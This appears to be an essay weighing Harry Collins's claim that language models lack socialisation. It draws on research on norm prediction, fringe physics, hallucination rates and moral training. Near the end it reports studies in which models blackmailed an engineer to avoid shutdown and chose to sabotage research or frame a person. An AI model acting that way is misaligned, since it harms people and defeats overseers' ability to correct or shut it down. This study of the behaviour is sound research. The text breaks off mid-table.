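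Blackwell is right about where the judgements come from, but this doesn't obviously count against the machine. A child's sense of what is dirty also comes from other people, and Collins himself thinks brains mostly extract knowledge from the groups around them. The objection is strong if a machine can only repeat what people have already said about the same case, but much weaker if it also gets new cases right.

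### Prejudice as a sign of socialisation

Some of the first clear evidence that word statistics carry social attitudes was unflattering. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan examined word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Software computes them from a corpus so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The three researchers took embeddings computed from a huge collection of web pages and measured how close each word was to a set of pleasant words *A* and a set of unpleasant words *B*:

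score(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers, which is larger when the words are used in more similar ways. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, which is harmless, but first names common among white Americans also scored as more pleasant than names common among black Americans. In a similar test, men's names were closer to words about careers and women's names to words about family. Psychologists had found the same associations in people by timing how quickly they paired such words. How closely the embeddings associated an occupation's name with women also correlated at about 0.9 with the share of women in that occupation.

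Collins sees the racism and sexism that software learns as signs that it can be socialised. The software picked up these attitudes from the surrounding society, as children do, without anybody programming them in. A 1980s expert system would have been racist only if somebody had written a racist rule.

This inference is fair, but it concerns only part of socialisation. The embeddings encoded an average of the attitudes of everyone who wrote the pages. A socialised adult also knows when voicing a common prejudice would end a job interview, and a single score for each word can't represent that. Testing for this knowledge requires judgements about particular behaviour in particular places.

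### Predicting what people find acceptable

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, ran such a test. They combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each language model to estimate the average American rating of every scenario, and averaged its five attempts. They compared each model's typical distance from the true averages with each person's.

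| Model | Average error (points) | People it beat | People it beat using whole numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison in the table favours the models, because they estimated an average rating, while the people said how appropriate they themselves found the behaviour. Strimling and his colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people giving such ratings are largely reporting what their society accepts. That is plausible for belching in church, but less so for kissing at the movies, where people may simply disagree.

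The same group later removed most of this problem. For *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), they asked 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers even when asked what others would say on average. However, people's errors differed, so pooling their estimates cancelled many of them. Pooling the models' estimates helped little because the models made similar mistakes. The best estimates came from combining people with models. Collins would presumably like this result, since it suggests that a group knows its norms much better than its typical member does.

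The 2025 study had already found shared mistakes. All four models rated mumbling at the movies as much less acceptable than Americans did. The researchers suggest that "mumble" is usually a critical word, and that the models did not adjust for the cinema, where speaking quietly is considerate. Three of the four also rated reading in church as far less acceptable than Americans did, perhaps because their ratings reflected reading a novel during the sermon, while the Americans had hymns and scripture in mind.

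Strimling and his colleagues suspect that such errors mark a limit of learning from text, but some look more temporary. GPT-5 rated reading in church too high rather than too low, and GPT-4.5's worst mistake, about waving to a friend in one's own room, almost vanished in Claude Sonnet 4. The mistakes also make it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the survey. Blackwell's objection is therefore much weaker here, because the models did well on hundreds of combinations that few people can ever have discussed in writing.

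The researchers' conclusion that a model can learn norms from "linguistic data alone" is slightly too strong, because all these models had also been through post-training, in which people rate answers partly for how appropriate they are. But raters are unlikely to have covered situations such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift, so most of the models' knowledge of norms probably came from the corpus.

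### What people write down and what they leave out

Americans are an easy case, since few societies have written so much about themselves online. How well a corpus represents other people and other parts of life depends on what it contains. AI companies publish few details, but the available figures suggest that spontaneous conversation is a very small part of the training text. In the Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, chat logs made up about 1% of the training mix and YouTube subtitles even less. Film and television subtitles, which are mostly scripted, added about 1.5%. Meta's 2024 account of its Llama 3 models listed shares for general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, computer code and multilingual text, but none for conversation. Web pages include forums where people answer each other, so these figures understate the amount of written conversation.

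Companies have also turned recorded speech into text. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, that is about nine billion words, or less than 0.1% of a corpus the size of Llama 3's. It is still far more speech than anyone hears in a lifetime, so selection is probably a bigger problem than quantity. People in videos usually know that they have an audience, and hardly anyone publishes recordings of family arguments. Much of what experts say to one another in private is missing too. Transcripts also leave out tone of voice, faces and whatever the speakers were looking at.

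Collins complains that people confuse the internet with the sum of human knowledge. He writes that a language model "is not born into a society, it is born into a body of text".

That text also represents some societies much better than others. English accounts for a little under half of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, while Hindi, with some 600 million speakers, accounts for around 0.2%. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain that training a model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations in exchange for better performance in common ones. The model therefore performs worse for groups that appear rarely in the corpus, and its output may not show that their situation was rare in the training data.

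### Norms in ninety societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested how accurately models estimate the norms of different societies. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, and asked GPT-5 and three newer models to estimate each society's average ratings.

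| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of the measured ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The first column of figures shows that the models identified well which behaviour people anywhere tend to accept. The other two columns show that they captured the differences between societies only roughly. They understated these differences by more than half and often misjudged which societies were stricter. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia filled in the same Arabic questionnaire, which makes the two countries a good test. None of the models reproduced the differences between them, whether the researchers asked in English or in Arabic.

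When the researchers named no society, the models' default answers were closest to the answers they gave for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the fourth. Even the answers for the United States were not especially accurate, and the default answers matched the surveyed norms of at least three other societies better than those of the United States.

The models did best on behaviour that people often regard as vulgar. GPT-5's estimates of how societies differ correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and his colleagues tentatively suggest that people discuss differences over vulgarity more openly in writing, though they caution that the survey covered only 15 behaviours. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but few explain where people chat and where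 they keep quiet. If this is right, a corpus is weakest on the norms that people find too obvious to mention, which are a large part of what Collins means by collective tacit knowledge.

The models also did poorly at estimating change over time. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, had covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the societies, so the researchers asked the models to estimate how ratings had changed in twenty years. The estimates from three of the four models correlated at least modestly with the measured changes. After the researchers removed the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones, which has obviously become more common, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates still did (0.35). This matters because embedding includes changing as a group's members do, though the two surveys questioned different people and some of the measured change may not be real.

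The models may have learned more from the corpus than the questions brought out, so these results don't prove that the missing knowledge is absent from it. Asking in local languages made the estimated differences larger and somewhat more accurate, although a large gap remained. The survey is also imperfect, since about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students. The models also sometimes did better than locals. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the mean ratings than 82% of the respondents did. For the other three models the figure was between 46% and 58%, and in some societies they did better than almost none of the respondents.

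Related studies have found similar distortions. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes research in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other societies. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested models' predictions of what happens after someone breaks a norm. Humans mostly preferred restraint, while the models predicted that onlookers would punish and intervene more. This may be because people are more likely to write about a confrontation than about the many times they let rudeness pass, although the models' post-training could also be the cause.

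### Newcomers or libraries

A larger and better balanced corpus would fix some of these faults, but some researchers think the trouble lies in learning from text at all. In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), the computer scientist Yonatan Bisk and his colleagues argued that words get their meaning from people's use of them to communicate, which their statistical distribution can't supply. They described five "world scopes", each giving a learner access to more of the world than the one before:

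1. **Corpus:** a limited collection of text, as in the field's past.
2. **Internet:** text on the scale of the web, which most researchers were using in 2020.
3. **Perception:** images, sound and other sensory data as well as text.
4. **Embodiment:** acting in a physical world.
5. **Social:** interacting with other people.

"Experience Grounds Language" argued that "you can't learn language from the radio" and treated the internet as a modern radio. This has aged badly as a forecast about fluency, since models that learned mainly from web text now converse very well, but it has held up better as a claim about social knowledge. A radio listener can learn how presenters talk, but nobody laughs at the listener's jokes or looks offended, and such reactions may be how people learn the unwritten norms that models get wrong. Collins would agree that social interaction is necessary, though he would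 not require much of a body first.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. They reject the idea that a model is any sort of newcomer. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and discards the rest, and a language model does something similar to text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

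This view explains both sides of the evidence rather well. A summary of what millions of people wrote should be good at predicting an average American's opinion, and should blur the differences between societies that wrote less. Such a summary can contain a great deal of a society's social life without being a member of that society. On this view, Blackwell's complaint describes how the technology works.

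But the analogy doesn't settle whether Collins's second premise is true. Farrell and his colleagues say that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that more data and computing power will not change this. They argue that people perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals, while models only sample and generate text and images. That contrast was clearer when models mostly answered questions. Companies now use them to carry out long tasks that involve checking results and changing plans. And if embedding only requires absorbing a group's language and judgements, a technology might manage it without being an agent.

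## Speech, trust and knowing one's limits

Nearly every adult in a society knows its everyday norms, so a large corpus contains many traces of them. At the edge of a science, a few dozen people may know something that none of them has written down. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argue that language models are weakest here. When an idea is new, almost no text about it exists. Specialists argue over it in laboratories and meetings, and most new ideas go no further. The rest appear in preprints, then journals, and eventually textbooks, by which time most of the disagreement has gone.

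A model that learns from text therefore gets new knowledge late. It also misses the conversations in which members of a group work out whose claims deserve attention. Missing these is the more serious problem, because the new knowledge would still reach the model eventually.

Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology. Researchers in these fields agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that their work consists of solving many set puzzles. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute at the forefront of such a science.

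### A capacitor on the bench

One of Collins's oldest examples is the TEA-laser, a gas laser that runs on high-voltage pulses from a capacitor, a device for storing electric charge. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench. A lead then had to run up to the top electrode, and the laser did not work. Builders who had spent time with a group whose laser did work copied its odd arrangement, with the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, and their lasers had a chance of working.

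The reason was inductance, the tendency of a wire to resist sudden changes in current. A longer lead has more of it, and a circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how long the wires are. The successful builders didn't need to know this. They were following a local tradition, although Collins and Thorne suspect that whoever invented the upside-down mounting was thinking about inductance. That explanation of the difference became common only later.

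The example may slightly overstate the value of speech, because a good photograph would also have shown where the capacitor went. But nobody could have told from the photograph that the position mattered.

The mounting is a case of relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't yet. The explanation is now in print, where a model can read it, so the example shows a delay rather than a permanent barrier. Collins and Thorne accept this, but answer that a science produces new unwritten knowledge for as long as it advances, so anyone or anything that learns only from texts will always be behind at the frontier. That seems right, though it is equally true of a human scientist in a distant laboratory who has only the diagram, except that the scientist could go and visit.

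### How physicists decide what to ignore

Visiting also teaches people whom to believe. Domain discrimination is an insider's ability to tell which people and sources in a field deserve to be taken seriously. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) describes how it works on arXiv, the server where physicists share papers before journals publish them. Its moderators divert some papers by professional physicists into a category called General Physics, at that time about 30 a month out of some 3,500. Physicists understood that these papers deserved less attention, but nothing on the site explained this, so a politician who downloaded one would have seen what looked like ordinary physics.

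The server also asks new contributors for endorsements from established ones. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, described the community as people he and his colleagues know and respect, plus the people they recommend. Collins and his co-authors conclude that the criteria are essentially social and amount to asking whether somebody is "one of us".

In a 2014 study, Collins looked at how individual physicists make the same judgement. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the basis of their work. The paper, by a physics professor at a university, argued that detectors whose light travels through a vacuum were not fit to detect the waves. One physicist praised its text, equations and figures, and remarked that "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." They still recognised it as fringe science and decided not to follow it up. Their reasons were roughly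 these:

- The style was wrong in ways that were hard to pin down.
- They had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never come across the article or anything similar by him.
- The author had little record of scientific accomplishment.
- The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of authors who cited one another.
- It was a typical cranky paper against relativity, and that sort of thing was past its sell-by date.

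Collins added his own reason, that years of training had already directed the physicists' attention to other journals and assumptions.

Collins and Thorne call these criteria "almost entirely tacit", which looks like an overstatement, since several of them concern public records. Anyone with access to the literature can find out how often other physicists cite a journal, or what else an author has published. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody would know where to set the limit on self-citation, and they wonder whether their own paper, which cites Collins many times, would pass.

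Style is harder to turn into a rule, but pretraining learns patterns without rules. The training penalty is the same whether a crank or a Nobel laureate wrote the text, so it doesn't indicate which writers to believe. However, a model that can identify a crank's writing from the first page will predict the second page better. Pretraining should therefore produce some ability to recognise fringe science, even though nobody has explained the difference. Collins and Thorne partly concede this when they say that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources.

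According to the paper, physicists would probably not accept statistics as a substitute for judgement, because a purely statistical standard would exclude every radical idea at the start. The physicists in the study knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. They sometimes considered wild ideas from people they respected, such as Joseph Weber's claim that his metal-bar detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed. This is a fair description of good judgement, but it doesn't separate people from models very well. The physicists' own reasons would have excluded an unknown Einstein too, and Weber's standing as a pioneer of the field is well documented, so a model could learn about it from text. The study also didn't test a machine, so it leaves open how much of the insiders' judgement a very thorough reader could reproduce.

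In their 2026 paper on models and science, Collins and colleagues put some insider questions to a panel of models. One was about a "breathing" gravitational wave, and some models made odd suggestions that ignored basic facts about the detectors, such as that nobody can turn them to face another way. The researchers also told the models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked for a write-up suitable for a physics journal. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that such a large black hole would make the signal's frequency too low for LIGO's search to include.

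The second mistake fits the theory, since people who work with the detector would probably absorb its limits without trying. The first fits less well, because the maximum mass of a neutron star is in astronomy textbooks, and a lack of conversation with physicists can't explain why models failed to mention it. The fact was probably in their training data, but they still wrote the paper.

### Eighteen models on vaccines

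Models do much better on settled questions. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 18 models (their table lists 19) whether vaccines cause autism. Every model rejected the link, and many mentioned Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 study, which started the scare.

Collins and Thorne explain that scientists gave the claim a fair hearing, found nothing in it and moved on. The written record now points one way, and a model trained on it follows. Where the record was still mixed, developers may have overruled it "by hand" during later training. The panel can't show which of these happened, but on either account the judgement came from people. (They explain in the same way why models missed a new twist on the Monty Hall puzzle that most human respondents noticed.)

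This is true, but most people also get their opinion of vaccines from scientists and doctors, and we don't usually say that they therefore lack judgement. The result also weakens Collins's worry from 2016 that a connected machine would substitute popularity for judgement. Plenty of people online blame vaccines for autism, but the models did not base their answers on how popular that claim is.

In the same month, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised to identify the causes of autism by September. Collins and Thorne plan to keep questioning the models to see whether political pressure or a wave of new papers changes their answers. This could be a much better test than the original panel, because a model that only followed the balance of text would drift towards a hundred poor studies from people with no standing in the field, which a well-trained doctor would presumably discount.

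### Ten papers from the fringe

Collins and colleagues built two chatbots that treated fringe physics as true, rather than waiting for the literature to change. They took their material from viXra (arXiv spelt backwards), a server for "alternative" papers. Most of its authors are qualified scientists who can write in the usual style.

The first chatbot dealt with the fine structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that is important in quantum theory. Physicists can measure it but cannot derive it from anything deeper. The second dealt with gravitational waves. For each subject, the physicists Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton spent about ten hours choosing ten viXra papers. Their colleagues uploaded these to a custom version of ChatGPT and wrote instructions for using them. The chatbot was to treat the papers as authoritative, avoid comparing them with mainstream physics and give no references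 that would lead back to viXra. It ran on the ordinary GPT-5.1 model, without retraining.

In November 2025 the team asked the first chatbot five questions and the second chatbot six, and asked ordinary ChatGPT the same questions. Experts marked the full answers out of ten for correctness. The table shows some of the results, with both experts' marks.

| Question | Physicist's short answer | Ordinary ChatGPT | Fringe chatbot |
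|---|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law explain the fine structure constant? | We don't know yet | 6 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Can the constant be derived from optimal packing? | No known connection | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | Yes | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
| Has LIGO detected them? | Yes | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |

On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe chatbot averaged 1.4. The fringe chatbot's output affirmed that gravitational waves exist and that LIGO has detected something, but described the waves as oscillations of a field or of the vacuum rather than ripples in spacetime. Its answer on the fine structure constant stated confidently that researchers had derived the number from packed spheres, knots and the golden ratio. The answers were stable when the team repeated the exercise, and using 15 papers instead of ten made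 no noticeable difference.

The paper's non-physicist authors say they could not have spotted the errors without help. That is surprising in Collins's case, given his success in the imitation games. Presumably the remark applies mainly to the fine structure constant.

The experiment shows that a fluent chatbot can mislead, and it is worrying how little effort this took. But it is weak evidence that models lack domain discrimination, because the instructions told the model not to use any. A physics graduate whose employer asked for a summary of ten viXra papers, with no comments on their quality, might write something very similar. We would learn about the graduate's obedience, and perhaps their scruples, but little about whether they could recognise a crank.

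The team would have needed a third condition to separate judgement from obedience, giving the chatbot the same ten papers without telling it to trust them. If it had still presented them as established physics, Collins would have had good evidence. The team could also have lifted the fringe chatbot's restrictions and asked it what a mainstream physicist would think of its sources. It might have answered sensibly, since ordinary ChatGPT, when giving its own marks, called the supposed link with the golden ratio a coincidence.

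Unlike the chatbot, the graduate has a reputation among physicists to lose. The graduate's friends, teachers and future employers all belong to the same scientific world, and most graduates would worry about what those people would think. The chatbot's lack of a reputation may matter a good deal for whether the public can trust such systems, but it is a different failing from being unable to tell good physics from bad.

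### Knowing when to say nothing

A competent member of a group also has to judge their own competence before speaking, which Collins calls reflexivity. A plumber asked about a heart murmur, for example, will normally suggest seeing a doctor. For his 2024 paper, Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, and it credited him with six books without indicating which entries might be wrong. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of books by other people.

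In June 2026, Collins, Thorne, Robert Evans and Paul Newbury published a classification of 13 kinds of failure in language models. Three are failures of reflexivity, four concern the way models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. They attribute the 13 mainly to where models get their information. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they argue that children acquire a "classroom sensibility". Along with facts, children learn to judge whether information is reliable, when they have enough evidence, and when to admit they aren't sure. Models instead have a "response imperative" and tend to produce an answer even without a reliable basis for one.

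The paper gives an example of each kind of failure. These examples show that the failures happen, but not how common they are or whether some models mostly no longer fail in these ways.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has measured something close to the response imperative. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software, and a model may decline to answer. When the firm launched it, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate as follows:

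rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

If a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right, gets 12 wrong and declines the other 18, its rate is 12/30, or 40%. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give a correct answer. The effort setting in the table below controls how much computation the model uses before answering.

| Model | Effort setting | Rate |
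|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The 59% comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the fall from 92% to 51% between two earlier OpenAI models. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from the firm's late October article on Gemini 4 Carbon. Small differences may not mean much, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy in October.

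The large differences between models are hard for Collins and Thorne to explain. None of these models had a childhood or went to school, so if missing socialisation made models guess, they should all guess at broadly similar rates. Current leading models range from 4% to 59%. The rate for Gemini 4 Carbon also nearly triples when a user raises the effort setting, which doesn't change where the model got its knowledge.

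Much of the spread more likely comes from how developers score their models. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right. If a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal scores zero, a guess scores *p* points on average, so guessing beats refusing whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. Training under the second rule should make a model refuse more often, even on the same corpus.

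A low rate does not prove reflexivity. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, scores 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon is a more interesting case because it was also among the strongest general models of the autumn.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows why the rate needs to be read together with accuracy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, both the highest of any model. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must get about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly, which puts its rate close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. No model from another company has a net score above 64, so the two Gemini models with rates of 4% can be right on at most about 65% of the questions. Fable gives more correct answers, but the Gemini models are much less likely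 to answer wrongly when they don't have the correct answer. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Collins could object that this restraint isn't real because developers trained it in. But children also learn restraint partly from teachers who mark their wrong answers, so he would need to show how the two kinds of training differ. He could argue more convincingly that AA-Omniscience tests only established facts, while a physicist's reflexivity also includes noticing when a request makes no sense. The models that wrote up an impossible neutron star did badly at that. For established facts, though, some developers have largely trained the response imperative out of their models, so it can't be a fixed property of everything that learns from text.

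### Letting models listen

If models fall short because they lack access to spoken conversation, developers could give them that access. Collins and Thorne think models can already handle fluent speech, or are just reaching that point, and they agree that such models might pick up more of the tacit knowledge that science depends on. Collins expressed a similar hope in 2024, suggesting that models that understood speech and recognised objects well enough might acquire something equivalent to a child's early socialisation at home.

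But Collins and Thorne think that simply adding speech to the corpus would be dangerous. Expert groups control who takes part in their conversations. A gravitational-wave physicist hears many half-formed ideas, but nearly all come from people who have trained for years and whose reputations their colleagues know. Training a model on all available speech would mix the physicists' ideas with those of everyone else who talks about gravity. Collins and Thorne compare this to social media, where claims also circulate without the boundaries that experts maintain. They believe developers could not control or correct so much new material afterwards.

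This is an argument against training on unrestricted speech, and developers could restrict it. They already choose which web pages to include in a corpus, and could in principle train a model on recordings from one research group. Speech itself may not be the obstacle, because Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as spoken discourse if the people writing them first got to know each other face to face. Much of the talk they have in mind therefore exists as text in private inboxes. Models lack access to it, but a laboratory could grant that access.

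Collins and Thorne consider this possibility too. They imagine placing a model among the gravitational-wave physicists and letting it learn from their conversation, as Collins did. They think that, like Collins, it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before entering the specialism. People are socialised in stages, from the family home to the specialist group, while a model takes in material from every stage without following that order.

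This reply creates a problem for Collins's theory. He passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in language tests without that apprenticeship, so either the apprenticeship adds little to what people can say, or the tests weren't demanding enough to detect the difference. Collins and Thorne seem to favour the second answer, since they say that something would be missing from his judgements despite the understanding he had demonstrated. In that case, passing the same tests would not show that a model had domain discrimination either.

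Researchers can at least experiment on the order of learning. They could train one model on general conversation, then on physics teaching, then on a laboratory's meetings, and train a second on the same material in random order. If the first model's judgments of new fringe papers were closer to the physicists', Collins and Thorne would have evidence that the structure of the training matters as well as its content. They favour experiments of this kind, partly because nobody could ethically run them on children.

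## Moral upbringing and correction after training

Collins thinks the order of learning matters most at the start of life. In his 2024 paper he argues that language models lack a moral upbringing, which he considers a defect of intelligence as well as behaviour. People can build knowledge together only if they can mostly trust what others tell them, so in his view something with no moral sense could not share in human intelligence. He writes that a human who behaved like ChatGPT might be called a psychopath, and that ChatGPT is worse because it does not know what truth is.

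Collins reaches this conclusion in roughly four steps:

1. Before they can read, children learn from their families that the world is stable and that what people say about it can be true.
2. This sense of truth and stability is the first building block of morality, and later moral learning rests on it.
3. A language model starts with writing, by every sort of writer, so it never acquires that building block.
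4. Adults can correct the model afterwards, but it will need a human-like upbringing to have a human-like moral sense.

The steps rely on his three stages of socialisation: primary (the family home), secondary (school) and tertiary (higher education or a trade). In his view, a language model starts most of the way through the secondary stage.

He writes "I am going to speculate" about both halves of the first step, and he only "suggests" the second. His main support is an imaginary parent who calls the same toy a rattle one day and a dog the next, and sometimes says it is blue and sometimes red. He says the child would never learn to name anything.

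That is probably true, but ordinary children cope with a lot of inconsistency. Bilingual children hear two names for the same things and learn both. Babies also seem to expect a stable world before they understand many words. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues found that five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through a box hidden behind it. Other research fits Collins's view better. Melissa Koenig and Catharine Echols reported in 2003 that 16-month-olds looked longer at a person who gave familiar objects the wrong names, so children appear to notice false statements well before they can read.

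The second step is weaker. Someone can be scrupulously accurate about rattles and still be cruel. Psychopaths learned their native language at home like everyone else, so a grasp of truth can't be enough for a moral sense. Families also teach children to share, to apologise and not to hit, and Collins's case would be stronger if he based it on all of this teaching.

### A newborn who can read

Collins argues that the lack of an upbringing would explain a model's moral failings even if the model were conscious. Many people would give the simpler explanation that the model isn't conscious and doesn't understand what it writes. In response, Collins imagines a newborn baby that can miraculously read and whose only introduction to the world is the whole of the internet. The baby would be conscious, but it would meet every opinion at once, with nobody to tell it which to trust. At best it would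 absorb the secondary and tertiary socialisation of the groups that write online. Collins concludes that it would form no stable picture of the world.

This clearly separates the two explanations, but the conclusion is a prediction about a purely hypothetical baby. Language models are the closest real case, and they do better than the prediction suggests. They estimate everyday norms well and reject the supposed link between vaccines and autism, though post-training may be part of the reason.

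He makes a better point about outliers. In ordinary life, a family with very unusual values tends to stay isolated, because other families don't reinforce those values. On the internet, people with extreme views attract followers and sometimes get rich. How often a value appears in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to how widely a society holds it.

### Correction by hired raters

Developers themselves found that a model straight from pretraining was unfit for public use. Collins calls their remedy retrospective socialisation, in which programmers act as surrogate parents and put back parts of a primary socialisation after pretraining. One of his examples comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. When asked how to make a bomb, an early version began a general overview of the steps, while the later version refused.

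Collins also cites a *TIME* investigation, which found that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to an outsourcing firm in Kenya, where poorly paid workers labelled the toxic ones. He notes that OpenAI could rely on Kenyan workers to make these judgements for Western customers, which suggests to him that the basic moral categories are common to many societies and that people learn them early.

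He describes this as a return of good old-fashioned AI, because humans are again putting their own judgements into the machine. The comparison is partly right, since people did decide which answers were acceptable. But the programmer of an expert system wrote rules, and the program had no guidance for cases they didn't cover. Raters judge examples, and training turns those examples into a more general tendency, which may or may not be the one the raters had in mind.

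Children also learn much of their morality through correction. Collins acknowledges this in a footnote but answers that children already have truth and consistency to build on. If he is right, corrections to a model should work for cases like the ones the raters saw and fail elsewhere, which developers can test.

### Written constitutions

At some companies, models now do part of the raters' work. According to Fortune (2026), the AI company Anthropic has its Claude models use written principles to criticise and revise their own answers during training. In the original 2022 version of this method, a model drafted an answer, criticised it using a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. These choices replaced human rankings of harmlessness in training the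 model that scores answers.

The early principles were short, often a single sentence. Anthropic's current document, which it calls a constitution, was 84 pages long when the company announced it in January 2026, according to *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026). *Claude’s Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) contrasts guiding a model by clear rules with cultivating good judgement. Anthropic mostly chose judgement, but kept a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

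Its primary author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, explained the aim to Valentine (2026) in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* She thinks developers should at the very least teach models to be good the way people teach each other, and that skipping this step "seems kind of crazy". Collins would agree that models need this teaching, but he and Askell differ over whether documents can provide it.

People wrote the constitution, with help from several Claude models, much as programmers wrote the rules of expert systems by hand. But a rule in an expert system took effect exactly as written, whereas the constitution is more like advice about how to live. It affects Claude only through training, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not match it. Like the old programs, the constitution stays the same until somebody revises it.

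An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the document "Aristotelian to its core" because it aims at good character more than at rules. But Aristotle might not have supported Anthropic's approach, because he thought lectures on ethics were of little use to people who had not formed good habits when young. Collins has a similar view of models.

### How far moral training carries

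In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly when researchers put them in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and how to stop it.

They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When a model was instead given a task and software tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave, probably in large part from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Collins could have predicted much of this, because the correction had covered one kind of situation and the models had been pretrained on a corpus in which badly behaved AIs are much more common than they should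 be.

The attempts to fix the problem are harder for him to explain. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it took the harmful option in three kinds of test, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount (million tokens) | Harmful choices |
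|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
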